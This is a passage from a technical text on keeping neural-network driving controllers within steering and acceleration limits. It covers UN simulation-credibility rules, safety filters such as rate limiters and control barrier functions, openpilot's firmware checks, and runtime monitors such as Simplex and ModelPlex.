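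### Simulation in UN Regulation 171

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024, sets approval rules for systems that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver remains responsible. Its Annex 5 describes how a manufacturer can show in writing that its simulation tools are credible enough for their results to count as evidence. Most of the annex consists of recommendations.

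In the annex, verification means checking whether the simulator meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it represents the real world well enough for its purpose. The "brake" action that accelerated the car in the highway study was a verification failure. The shortage of hard braking in the simulated traffic would be a validation failure if the purpose were to test for collisions.

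For verification, the manufacturer should estimate the numerical errors, including those from the time step, and keep them small enough not to affect the validation. It should also search widely for combinations of inputs that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic, which would reveal the oscillating wheels in the example above. Finally, it should run a sensitivity analysis, varying the model's parameters and recording the effect on the results, to identify the parameters that need the most careful measurement.

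The manufacturer validates the simulation by comparing virtual and real tests. The annex suggests comparing signals such as speed and acceleration over time, and events such as the start of braking. The manufacturer can validate the steering, braking and powertrain models separately, as well as the whole system. It should then estimate the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, and calculate how uncertain the results are. Depending on that uncertainty, it has to add "proper safety margins" when it uses the simulations. The subtraction in the table above applies such a margin.

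The manufacturer chooses and justifies the threshold for how closely simulation and reality must agree, as the annex sets no figure. The assessor audits the documents, may test the complete tool, and may ask for tests to be repeated if the virtual results do not match the physical ones. The manufacturer should also be able to trace every result to the tool version that produced it, and to rerun any random simulation with the same outcome.

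Simulation supplements physical tests under Regulation 171. The authority still tests the car on a track and on public roads, and the manufacturer can use virtual tests as additional evidence for other situations. The Council of the European Union listed the regulation among those that the UN's vehicle forum might amend in June 2026, so anyone preparing an approval should check for a newer version than the 2024 text.

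### The 2026 rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems, which do all of the driving while they are active. One text, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, does not apply automatically anywhere. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith describe it for Canadian readers in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, each country that signed the underlying agreement is expected to start its own process for incorporating all or part of the regulation.

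Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under the United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the contracting parties have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a wait of roughly one month, which does not match the notice.

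Under the new rules, manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News reports that the test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system and must keep monitoring the vehicles after they go on sale.

A safety case brings the evidence together. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes it as a structured set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. For the steering limits, one claim might be that lateral jerk stays below 5 m/s³ on motorways at up to 30 m/s. The argument would be that the simulated margin is larger than the model error, and the evidence would include the simulated runs, the paired drives and the test with a halved time step. This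 structure makes gaps easier to find. For example, if all the paired drives were on dry roads, the evidence would not support the claim for wet roads.

The rules contain few fixed tests. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Manufacturers therefore have more freedom in how they use simulation, but they also have to justify more. Mileage alone will probably not be enough. In *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, Foretellix interprets Regulation 185 as requiring manufacturers to prove that their tests cover the operational design domain, with documented methods, metrics and targets. Foretellix sells tools for measuring such coverage, so it has an interest in this interpretation.

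In documents that GlobalAutoRegs lists for a working group meeting in October 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provisions for assessing them, and the European Commission reviewed gaps in the testing and credibility rules. Japan proposed examining whether systems in which a single AI model does the whole driving task need their own requirements. It was concerned that such systems are hard to inspect, that their behaviour can be difficult to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident.

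## Forcing commands to stay within the limits

A few lines of code between the network and the actuators can enforce the steering limits at every step, whatever the network outputs. Such code is a safety filter, a component that changes a command when necessary to satisfy stated constraints. Stricter goals, such as always being able to stop in time, need more complex filters.

### Clipping and rate limiting

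With the fixed limits of the running example, the simplest filter looks like this:

```
function limit(command, prev):
    low  = max(-0.5, prev - 0.04)
    high = min( 0.5, prev + 0.04)
    return min(max(command, low), high)
```

Here `prev` is the angle that the function returned one control period earlier. If `prev` is between −0.5 and 0.5 rad, then `low ≤ prev ≤ high`, so the range from `low` to `high` is never empty. The function returns an angle in this range, which satisfies both limits. That angle becomes the next `prev`, so the same argument applies to every later step.

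The proof only holds if the starting value, normally the wheel angle when the system switches on, is valid. If a miscalibrated sensor reports 0.6 rad, `low` is 0.56 and `high` is 0.5. The function then returns 0.5 rad, a change of 0.10 rad, which is two and a half times the rate limit. The function also mishandles missing values. In Python, it returns "not a number" if the command is "not a number", so the limiter should check for that first and return `prev` instead.

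If the wheels are at 0.10 rad and the network commands −0.20 rad, the limiter returns 0.06 rad, then 0.02, −0.02 and so on, reaching −0.20 rad at the eighth step. At 5 m/s, the car travels 4 m in eight control periods. If the wheels had turned at once, the car would by then be 0.60 m to the side of its original line. With the limiter, it is only 0.08 m to the side because it first keeps turning the wrong way. If the network was steering around a parked vehicle, the car may well hit that vehicle even though every steering angle was within the limits.

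The proof also covers only the commands the limiter sends. With the lagging steering actuator from the check of a recorded run, the steering angle briefly changes faster than 0.4 rad/s unless the limiter lets the steering command change by at most 0.017 rad per control period instead of 0.04 rad.

### When the limits contradict each other

The speed-dependent angle limit of the running example, arctan(3L/v²), shrinks as the car speeds up. Suppose the car is moving at 3.85 m/s with its wheels at 0.5 rad, just within the limit, and accelerates at 3 m/s². One control period later, the speed is 4.15 m/s and the angle limit is 0.44 rad, but the rate limit lets the wheels return only to 0.46 rad, so no angle satisfies both limits. If the limiter gives priority to the rate limit, the lateral acceleration stays above 3 m/s² for six control periods and peaks at 3.3 m/s².

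A designer can test for such conflicts before the car ever drives. For every speed v, and every speed v′ that the car can reach one control period later, the limits must satisfy

δmax(v′) ≥ δmax(v) − rmax(v′)·Δt

If they do, an angle within the old limit can always get within the new one in time. The test involves only two numbers, so checking a fine grid of speeds is enough, with a small allowance for the gaps between grid points. In the running example, the test fails for starting speeds from about 3.75 to 4.6 m/s. Capping the acceleration at 1.8 m/s² in that range, while the wheels are near their limit, removes the conflict. The reachable speeds should include those the car gains by rolling downhill.

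A third limit, on steering acceleration, makes this harder. The steering limiter in ros2_control, an open-source framework for robot controllers, has separate functions for position, velocity and acceleration. Suppose the steering rate is limited to 0.4 rad/s and the steering acceleration to 1 rad/s². Wheels steering at the full rate then need 0.08 rad to stop, so they have to start slowing down at 0.42 rad to stay within the angle limit of 0.5 rad. A limiter that checks only the next step lets them continue at the full rate to 0.5 rad, where it must break either the angle limit or the acceleration limit.

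The review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the general problem that some states satisfy every constraint now, but no sequence of commands from them can prevent a later violation. A filter therefore has to keep the car inside an invariant set.

### Projection onto a constraint set

Clipping is a special case of projection, which replaces the command u_net with the closest permitted one:

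minimise ‖u − u_net‖² subject to u ∈ C(x)

Projection replaces the network's commands with the closest point in C(x), the set of commands permitted in state x. For a single command limited to a range, this is the same as clipping. Projection is useful when a constraint links several commands. Suppose a slippery road can provide a total acceleration of at most 2.5 m/s², and the network's commands would produce 1.8 m/s² of braking and 2.4 m/s² of cornering. Each is below 2.5 m/s², so clipping them separately changes nothing, but because they act at right angles, they combine to 3.0 m/s². Projection scales both by five sixths, to 1.5 and 2.0 m/s².

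If C(x) is convex and not empty, the closest point exists, is unique and satisfies every constraint. Commands that are already permitted pass unchanged. If C(x) is empty, no command satisfies every constraint, so the designer has to decide in advance which one to drop.

The result also depends on the units. If the filter measures distance in m/s² and radians, a steering change of 0.01 rad counts the same as a braking change of 0.01 m/s², even though at 25 m/s the steering change alters the lateral acceleration by 2.3 m/s². Each command therefore needs a weight that reflects its effect on the car.

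### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function assigns a number h to every state. States with h ≥ 0 form the safe set, and at each step the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_net‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The constant α sets how fast h may fall. This limit tightens as h approaches zero, and at zero h may not fall at all, so a car that starts in the safe set stays there. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) notes that for systems whose motion depends linearly on the command, choosing a command under this constraint is often a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly.

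Take a car that approaches a stationary lorry and may brake at no more than 3 m/s². A suitable function is the gap minus the stopping distance, h = d − v²/6. Its rate of change is −v − v·a/3, so with α = 0.5 per second the constraint becomes

a ≤ 3·(0.5·h/v − 1)

At h = 0 this requires braking at exactly 3 m/s², which the car is allowed to do. If h were d instead, its rate of change would be −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the filter could not change that rate by adjusting the acceleration command.

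The guarantee assumes that the filter acts continuously. A car that updates its command every 0.1 s needs either a small extra margin or the discrete version of the condition, which limits how far h may fall from one step to the next.

Finding h is the hard part. One method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, computes a suitable h on a grid over all states. With 100 values for each of six state variables, the grid has 10^12 points. Once h has been computed, though, the car can evaluate it quickly.

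### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter plans ahead instead. At every step it looks for a sequence of commands u0, u1, … that solves

minimise ‖u0 − u_net‖²

subject to three conditions. The predicted states must follow the vehicle model, they must satisfy all limits, and the last one must lie in a set where a simple backup controller can keep the car within its limits indefinitely. For the lorry, this set could consist of all states in which the car is standing still. The filter applies u0 and solves the problem again one control period later.

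If the first problem has a solution and the model is exact, every later problem has a solution too, because the rest of the old plan, followed by the backup controller, is still valid. If the solver runs out of time, the filter can apply the next command from the old plan. This argument doesn't hold when the model has errors, unless the designer tightens the limits to allow for them.

The table shows both filters at 15 m/s, when the network commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² towards the lorry. The stopping distance is 37.5 m.

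| Gap | Barrier filter applies | Predictive filter applies |
|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 60 m | −0.75 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 45 m | −2.25 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 39 m | −2.85 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 37.5 m | −3 m/s² | −3 m/s² |
| 30 m | no solution | no solution |

The predictive filter passes the network's commands through unchanged for longer and then brakes hard. The barrier filter brakes earlier, and a larger α would delay its braking.

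In the last row, the lorry comes into view too late for the car to stop at 3 m/s². Stopping within 30 m takes 3.75 m/s², which the brakes can easily deliver on a dry road, so a filter that treats 3 m/s² as absolute would cause a crash to respect a limit meant for normal driving. Designers usually avoid this with slack, a variable that lets the solution violate a constraint but heavily penalises the violation. With slack on the 3 m/s² limit, the optimisation has a solution again, but it no longer guarantees that the car stays within that limit. Slack on the stopping condition would be much more dangerous, because it would let the filter choose commands that leave too little room to stop before the lorry.

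Both filters choose the smallest change to the present command, even if it leads to larger changes later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* addresses this with a learned function that estimates the smallest total change from the original controller over the rest of the drive. The method keeps the barrier constraints hard and allows slack only in other constraints, so it has a solution whenever the ordinary barrier filter does.

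Another drawback of planning is its computing time. Developers often use a network because it is faster than an MPC, but a predictive filter solves much the same kind of problem as an MPC at every step. They can train another network to replace the planning. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) does this for human-driven vehicles at the limits of tyre grip. The network learns from trajectories that only just avoid a violation, because these mark the edge of the safe set. But a learned filter can also make errors, so it needs the same kinds of testing and proof as a learned controller.

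### Training the network to respect the limits

A penalty in the reward makes violations rarer, but the best controller may still accept a few. Constrained training sets an explicit target instead. It maximises the average reward subject to a condition that the average number of violations stays below a budget d. A common method subtracts λ times the number of violations from the reward and adjusts λ as training proceeds:

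λ ← max(0, λ + η·(violations − d))

The weight λ rises while the network breaks the limits more often than the budget allows, and falls when it breaks them less often. The developer no longer has to guess the right penalty, and η only sets how fast λ changes. But the budget limits only the average violation rate. With a budget of one violation per thousand steps and ten steps per second, a controller that meets its target may exceed a limit on average once every 100 seconds. With a budget of zero, λ keeps rising until no sampled run contains a violation, but this doesn't prove that other runs will be free of violations.

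An output layer can satisfy the limits by construction. The scaled tanh layer described at the start does this for the steering angle. To include the steering rate, the developer also feeds in the previous angle, computes `low` and `high` as in the limiter, and lets the last layer compute

δ = low + (high − low)·(1 + tanh z)/2

where z is the network's unrestricted output. Because tanh z lies between −1 and 1, δ lies between `low` and `high` for all weights and all inputs. For constraints that link several commands, the last layer can be a projection.

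The tanh layer gives the same guarantee as a separate limiter with the same limits, but training works differently. When a limiter clips a command, a small change to that command has no effect on the applied angle, so the gradient through the limiter is zero and gives no information on how to improve. The tanh layer still provides a gradient, although it is small near the ends of the range. However, the proof for a separate limiter remains valid after someone retrains or replaces the network.

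### Filters in experiments

Filters can make a large difference. In the highway study by Prebet and colleagues, a shield prevented every crash.

*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much a controller's safety record depends on which constraints its filter covers. The filter predicts the effect of each command with a model fitted to data, and adds a margin for the model's errors. In tests on a simulated drone that started in safe states and followed a feasible three-dimensional path, the controller never broke a constraint that the barrier covered, but it broke constraints without a barrier in 12.6 per cent of steps. Similarly, a filter that covers only a car's steering angle could always keep the angle within its limit while the steering rate often exceeds its own.

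Earlier versions of this work reported zero violations for balancing a pole on a cart. After an audit, a corrected evaluation of the earlier learning method found violations in about 14 per cent of steps. With the current version's method, the controllers have no violations of the covered constraints on that task. Recorded runs are still worth checking when a filter is used, because the check would also reveal a fault in the filter.

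The margin for model errors was unreliable too. One fixed margin was large enough in anywhere from 0.3 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on which trained controller was driving. A margin measured while one controller collects data is therefore a poor guide to the margin needed for the next, which drives the system into different states. The same applies to a car if its engineers measured the vehicle model's error with an earlier version of the network. The filter's formal guarantee holds only if the margin covers the model error and the solution uses no slack.

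### What enforcement costs

A rate limiter delays large corrections. Suppose a network driving a car at 25 m/s on a motorway commands a steering angle that swings 0.012 rad to each side once a second. The command changes at up to 0.075 rad/s, but the jerk limit allows only 0.022 rad/s. The limiter turns the smooth swing into a zigzag of 0.0055 rad to each side that lags about 0.17 s behind. A swing a quarter as large passes without delay, so the delay appears only in large corrections, when it does the most harm. If the controller reacts to the car's weak response by steering further, the delay grows and the car can begin to swing from side to side.

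A rate limit contributed to the crash of a Saab JAS 39 Gripen fighter during a display over Stockholm on 8 August 1993. The pilot moved the stick quickly and far, and the control surfaces reached their maximum rate and lagged behind his commands. His corrections came too late and made the motion worse, until he lost control and ejected. The limit was in the actuators, but a limit in software causes the same lag.

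If a network trained without the filter, its training data don't include this lag. Every command in the data took effect as sent, but in the car the filter may replace a command with a different one. The usual remedy is to include the filter in the training simulator and give the network the last applied angle as an input.

A filter can also interfere with reinforcement learning. Many methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the total reward that follows a command, and adjust the controller towards commands with a high predicted reward. If the critic learns only from commands that the filter let through or substituted, it has no data on the blocked commands and may predict high rewards for them. The controller then keeps producing commands that the filter has to change. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* describes this problem and reports that one of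 its two learning methods needed a penalty for every filter intervention to train reliably.

The filter also prevents useful manoeuvres. In the first example, the car moved 0.08 m sideways instead of 0.60 m. A developer can measure this loss by running the same scenarios with and without the filter and comparing collisions and lane departures as well as limit violations.

### openpilot

openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system from the company comma.ai, combines a large neural network with a small limiter. It connects to ordinary cars and takes over their adaptive cruise control and lane centring, while the driver has to stay alert. The neural network runs on the main device. Separate firmware, on a microcontroller between that device and the car, checks every control message before it reaches the car.

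The firmware matters more now that fewer conventional steps separate the network from the car. Earlier versions of openpilot passed the network's planned path to an MPC, which worked out how to follow it. According to *openpilot 0.10*, comma has since removed the MPC for steering, and for acceleration in "Experimental" mode.

*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* sets out three principles. The driver must always pay attention, the driver must always be able to take over at once, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. The firmware enforces the second principle and most of the third. It allows control messages only while cruise control is on, and stops allowing them once the driver presses the brake pedal. comma's developers conclude that none of the system's functional safety depends on the neural network, and invite users to modify the network as long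 as they leave the firmware and the driver monitoring alone.

This argument relies on the driver. The developers say that for this kind of system "doing nothing is always a safe option", but a car without a driver can't use "do nothing" as its safe state. Even with a driver, the claim is strong. If the wheels instantly straightened at 25 m/s in a bend of 250 m radius, the car would be 1.25 m off its path after one second. ISO's lane keeping standard therefore requires a system to fade out its steering smoothly when it goes into stand-by. In 2018, comma set a goal of giving the driver at least one second after a sudden loss of steering before the car deviates significantly.

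#### The limits

The firmware blocks a message that breaks a limit instead of clipping it, so the software on the main device has to keep its commands within the firmware's limits. In 2018, comma limited acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s², which it described as more cautious than the ISO recommendation for cruise control. Later test code for Ford cars contains the same values. The software on the main device also has its own, lower limits. For Toyota cars, one version commanded at most 1.5 m/s², which comma chose for tuning reasons. *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner*, an older version of the planning software, lowers the maximum planned acceleration as speed rises, from 1.6 m/s² at a standstill to 0.8 m/s² at 25 m/s and 0.6 m/s² at 40 m/s.

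For steering, comma's *Safety* page translates the lateral limits in the ISO standards for lane keeping and cruise control into a reaction time of 0.9 s, which is how long the car takes to move 1 m sideways with the strongest steering allowed. The lane keeping limits alone give nearly the same figure. A half-second average jerk of 5 m/s³ allows the lateral acceleration to jump to 2.5 m/s² at once and to 3 m/s² half a second later. By then the car is 0.31 m off its path and moving sideways at 1.25 m/s, and it reaches 1 m after 0.88 s. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has only 0.85 m on either side, so it crosses the line before the 0.9 s are over unless the driver intervenes.

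The firmware's older limits for Ford cars show why a fixed limit is not enough. Those cars accept commands as a curvature (one divided by the radius of the path), and the firmware allowed up to 0.02 per metre, a radius of 50 m. At 25 m/s, this limit alone would permit a lateral acceleration of 12.5 m/s². A second limit slowed the build-up. At that speed, each message could raise the curvature by only 0.0001 per metre, which adds 0.06 m/s² of lateral acceleration. Above 10 m/s, the commanded curvature also had to stay within 0.002 per metre of the measured one. These rules gave the driver time to react, but none capped the lateral acceleration at 3 m/s².

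comma changed this in 2025. For Tesla cars, *openpilot 0.9.9* introduced limits based on a maximum lateral acceleration and jerk that are the same at all speeds, and announced the same scheme for Ford, Nissan and some Toyota models. In effect, this is the speed-dependent check of the running example, performed in the car before each command takes effect.

#### The tests

The firmware's tests use commands on both sides of each limit. For Ford cars, one test sends about 190 braking and acceleration commands between −5.5 and 4 m/s², with the system switched on and off. The firmware must let a command through only if the system is on and the value is between −3.5 and 2 m/s². Zero, which means "inactive", is exempt from this rule. Other tests repeat the steering rate check at 80 speeds, with one command exactly at the limit and another just beyond it.

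One of these tests checks the speed measurement, because an error in it makes a speed-dependent limit wrong. If the car is moving at 25 m/s but the limiter in the running example receives a reading of 23 m/s, it permits a lateral acceleration of 3.5 m/s² instead of 3. The Ford firmware therefore compares two speed signals and withdraws permission to control the car if they differ by more than 2 m/s.

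The documentation of *opendbc*, the repository that now contains the firmware, lists further checks. An analysis program searches the code for common errors and violations of MISRA C:2012, a set of rules for writing C programs in safety-related systems. A mutation test plants violations of these rules and confirms that the program reports them. Every supported car variant has its own tests, and together these must execute every line of the safety code. comma requires anyone who publishes a modified version of the safety code to keep and pass the full set of tests, and bans users from its servers if their version breaks this rule.

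Executing every line of code is a weaker test than trying every input value, as the coverage scores for neural networks also showed. A limiter, however, can be checked completely. If the command and the previous angle are 16-bit integers, each speed setting has about 4.3 billion combinations, and a computer can try them all within minutes. A formal proof can also cover all speeds. The proof for the limiter at the start of this section takes one paragraph, while closed-loop controllers with a few hundred neurons are still difficult for neural network verifiers.

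#### The angle sensor

A proof about the limiter's code doesn't cover the measurements that the code receives. openpilot's developers have warned about this in connection with a trick that some hobbyists use. Many cars can steer with great force while parking, and a false speed signal makes this force available on the motorway. The developers consider external code that limits the steering rate an inadequate safeguard, because it relies on the steering angle sensor. Carmakers did not design this sensor for safety-critical use, and it can fail in many ways that usually have no consequences. When the developers tried the trick in a Toyota Prius on a closed airstrip, one of them thought the car was going to flip.

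In their view, a proper rate limit belongs inside the power steering unit, which can calculate the rate from how it drives its own motor. An external limiter can avoid using the sensor by storing the last angle it sent, as the pseudocode above does. It then limits the rate of its own commands correctly even if the sensor fails, but it cannot detect when the wheels are at a different angle from the one it sent.

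## Monitoring the controller while it drives

A limiter or safety filter depends on measurements and often on a vehicle model, and either can be wrong on the road. A runtime monitor checks signals during the drive. When a check fails, the monitor raises an alarm or hands control to a fallback controller, which is simpler and better understood than the learned controller.

### Commands, achieved values and the model

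A monitor can check the command, the achieved value, and whether the car and its surroundings still behave as the vehicle model assumes. Checking only the command is not enough, even if a limiter works perfectly.

If a faulty speed sensor reads too low, the limiter permits too much steering, as described for openpilot. A command monitor that uses the same sensor also accepts the excessive steering. An accelerometer detects when the resulting acceleration exceeds the 3 m/s² limit because its reading does not depend on the speed sensor.

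On an icy road, the achieved deceleration can be within the limit even when the car is braking too weakly. If the network commands braking at 3 m/s² and the ice allows only 1 m/s², both values are within the limit, but stopping from 25 m/s takes 312 m instead of 104 m. To detect the problem, the monitor has to compare the measured deceleration with the one the model predicts.

This comparison must allow for sensor errors and small disturbances such as wheel slip. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) does this by checking whether any true state within the sensor's error range could have produced the measurements. Suppose the speed sensor can be wrong by 0.1 m/s and the model lets the braking differ from the command by 0.5 m/s². In one control period of 0.1 s, the measured speed may then fall by 0.05 to 0.55 m/s. The true fall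 on ice is 0.10 m/s, so two successive measurements may not reveal the ice. After three periods, the measured fall must be at least 0.55 m/s under the model, but can be at most 0.50 m/s on ice. A monitor that carries its bounds forward from one measurement to the next therefore detects the ice within 0.3 s of the brakes taking effect.

The same kind of check helps when a sensor loses an obstacle. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports highway tests in which the car ahead vanished from the perception output for more than 0.4 s, braking began 0.6 s late on average, and 27.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision. A car 40 m ahead cannot disappear within one control period, so if it vanishes from the perception output that quickly, a monitor can treat this as a fault rather than an empty road.

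### Simplex

The Simplex design combines a learned controller, a fallback controller and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the car safe if it took over, not how well the learned controller drives.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as a set of states that satisfy every constraint and that the system never leaves if the fallback takes over inside the set. The set is therefore an invariant of the closed loop formed by the fallback and the car.

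Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry at 15 m/s and its fallback brakes at 3 m/s². The state is recoverable if the gap is at least 37.5 m. At a gap of 38 m, the network commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². A monitor that checks only the present state accepts this command. One control period later, the gap is 36.5 m and the stopping distance is 38.0 m, so the fallback can no longer prevent a crash. The monitor therefore has to predict the state that the command leads to and switch to the fallback if that state is not recoverable.

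The condition for returning control to the network must be stricter than the condition for taking it away, or the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, balanced a pendulum on a rotating arm and used an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The fallback took over when the index reached 1 and returned control only when it fell below 0.1. Their monitor also checked that the network's outputs arrived on time. It ran in a separate virtual machine so that a software failure on the network's side could not disable it.

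The hard part is estimating the recoverable set. The monitor switches unnecessarily if the estimate is too small and too late if it is too large. Nesti and colleagues sampled the edge of their estimated set while varying the pendulum model's parameters by 5 per cent. They found no unrecoverable state, but they note that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. For a second test vehicle, a small rover, they used experiments to set the distances at which the monitor limits its speed, because the rover's wheels slid on the corridor floor.

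A set of safe states computed for dry roads is far too large on ice. *SL1-Simplex* (2020) addresses such changes by switching the fallback between stored vehicle models and a model learned during the drive. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes the vehicle's reachable set online, a short time ahead, and switches to the fallback if that set meets an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set. Computing the set online accounts for the current situation but takes more computing time on board.

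### From detection to braking

The fallback also needs room for the delay between a dangerous event and the car's response. This is a plausible delay for a car at 25 m/s:

| Source of delay | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next sensor sample, at worst | 0.1 s | 2.5 m |
| Processing the sample | 0.1 s | 2.5 m |
| Filter that requires three warnings in a row | 0.2 s | 5.0 m |
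| Brakes responding | 0.3 s | 7.5 m |
| Total | 0.7 s | 17.5 m |

With this delay, the car needs 122 m to stop instead of 104 m. If the network accelerates the car at 1 m/s² until the brakes respond, the car needs 128 m.

For steering, the same delay can take the car out of its lane. A wrong command that produces 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration moves the car 0.74 m sideways in 0.7 s. Countersteering just as hard stops the sideways motion only after another 0.74 m. The total of about 1.5 m exceeds the 0.85 m of room on either side in the openpilot example, so the car crosses the line even though its lateral acceleration never exceeded the limit.

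Experiments by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, show how much unmodelled delay and slip can matter. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 m of a path, with a control period of 0.05 s. Before driving, they used reachability analysis to compute recoverable sets for different ranges of path curvature. During the drive, the monitor combined the sets that applied to the curve ahead. In 4,000 simulations with the same vehicle model as the analysis, predicting one control period ahead was enough, and the largest deviation was 0.98 m. On the real robot, with deliberately injected faults, it was not:

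| Prediction ahead | Largest deviation | Fallback interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

Even if the 70 interventions in the last row were a random sample, a violation rate of about 4 per cent would still be plausible. Jäger and colleagues chose the longer prediction by trial, but suggest including slip and actuator delay in the offline analysis instead. The monitor's computing time was small, 0.03 ms on average and 4.1 ms at worst. The robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path in three runs on an urban track, using a network trained to imitate a human driver and a prediction of 0.6 s.

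### Deriving a monitor from a proof

ModelPlex is a method for deriving a monitor from a model that someone has already proved safe. Prebet and colleagues explain it with a car on a line. Its position p must stay positive, and the controller sets its velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The model permits any velocity that satisfies

p + T·v > 0

The left-hand side is the car's position after T seconds. The car moves at constant velocity between decisions, so if its position is positive at the start and after T seconds, it is positive throughout. The next decision then also starts from a positive position, so the same argument applies to every later decision.

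This proves the model safe, but the real controller may be a network that does not follow the model. ModelPlex derives a condition for whether the model could also have chosen v⁺, the velocity that the controller has just chosen. Apart from terms for the clock and the unchanged position, the condition is p + T·v⁺ > 0. With p = 2 m and T = 0.5 s, the monitor accepts −3 m/s, which leads to 0.5 m, and rejects −5 m/s, which leads to −0.5 m. A monitor that checked only p > 0 would accept both velocities and raise the alarm too late.

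ModelPlex can derive a check of the physical model in the same way. If the car starts at 2 m and moves at −3 m/s, it should be at 0.5 m after half a second. If a sensor accurate to 0.1 m measures its position as 0.2 m instead, the proof's assumptions no longer hold, even though the command was permitted.

These conditions use exact real numbers, but computers round. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes how VeriPhy turns a proved model into executable code and proves that the translation is correct. If the monitor rejects the controller's chosen action, the VeriPhy approach replaces it with the fallback's action.

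Justified Speculative Control instead picks the permitted action that the network rates highest. If a network gives accelerating a probability of 0.6, idling 0.3 and braking 0.1, and the monitor rejects only accelerating, VeriPhy's fallback brakes, while Justified Speculative Control idles. In the highway study, where both methods prevented every crash, the car idled in 6.3 per cent of steps with Justified Speculative Control and never with VeriPhy. Justified Speculative Control suits networks that choose from a short list of actions. When a network outputs a single steering angle, there is no second-ranked action to pick, so the natural equivalent is to project the angle onto the permitted range.

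Justified Speculative Control normally applies its safety check only while the surroundings match the model. In the highway study, the simulator differed from the model so often that this rule would have switched the check off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore relaxed the rule to keep the check active whenever the car was in a state from which the proof guarantees safety. A mismatch between the model and the road should trigger a cautious response and never silently disable the check.

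### Evaluating temporal logic during a drive

If a formula requires a signal to always stay within a limit, the monitor only has to store the smallest margin so far and update it with each sample. Formulas with deadlines are harder to monitor. Suppose the lateral acceleration may exceed 3 m/s² only if it returns to the limit within 0.5 s. If it reaches 3.4 m/s² and has fallen to 3.2 m/s² after 0.2 s, the result is still undecided. The margin for this event is the largest margin reached within the 0.5 s, so it is at least −0.2 m/s² and may still become positive. An online monitor can report such bounds before the final result, but it can confirm a violation only when the deadline has passed.

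*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that some properties a verifier can prove are impossible to monitor directly. For example, "the car could still stop in time" is about a manoeuvre that the car may never perform, so the monitor has to calculate a stopping distance instead.

The evaluation must also keep up with the sensors. *SENTIL* (2026) tested an existing monitoring tool that took 47 ms per result, too long for data arriving every 2 ms. Reducing the rate to 20 samples a second added 50 ms of delay, in which a car at 25 m/s travels 1.25 m. SENTIL was 74 times faster than the existing tool. In another test, it checked 60 requirements 85 times a second on a small Raspberry Pi computer during a two-hour drive.

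### Warning before a limit is broken

A predictive monitor estimates whether a violation is coming, sometimes using only simple physics. If a map shows a bend with a radius of 150 m, a car at 25 m/s will need 4.2 m/s² of lateral acceleration there. Slowing to about 21 m/s reduces this to 3 m/s² and takes 29 m of braking at 3 m/s². The car also keeps moving at full speed during the 0.7 s delay from the table, so the warning must come at least 47 m before the bend.

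Violations that depend on other traffic are harder to predict. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, trained a small network to predict collisions of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the CARLA simulator. It reads the outputs of Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules over the last ten frames. A frame counts as unsafe if a collision follows within three seconds. Cheng and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that about 5 or 1 per cent of safe frames would cause a false alarm:

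| | Highway cut-in | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe frames missed, 5% false alarms | 53.0% | 23.7% |
| Unsafe frames missed, 1% false alarms | 82.4% | 45.7% |
| Mean warning time, 5% false alarms | 2.31 s | 2.48 s |
| Mean warning time, 1% false alarms | 2.03 s | 2.07 s |
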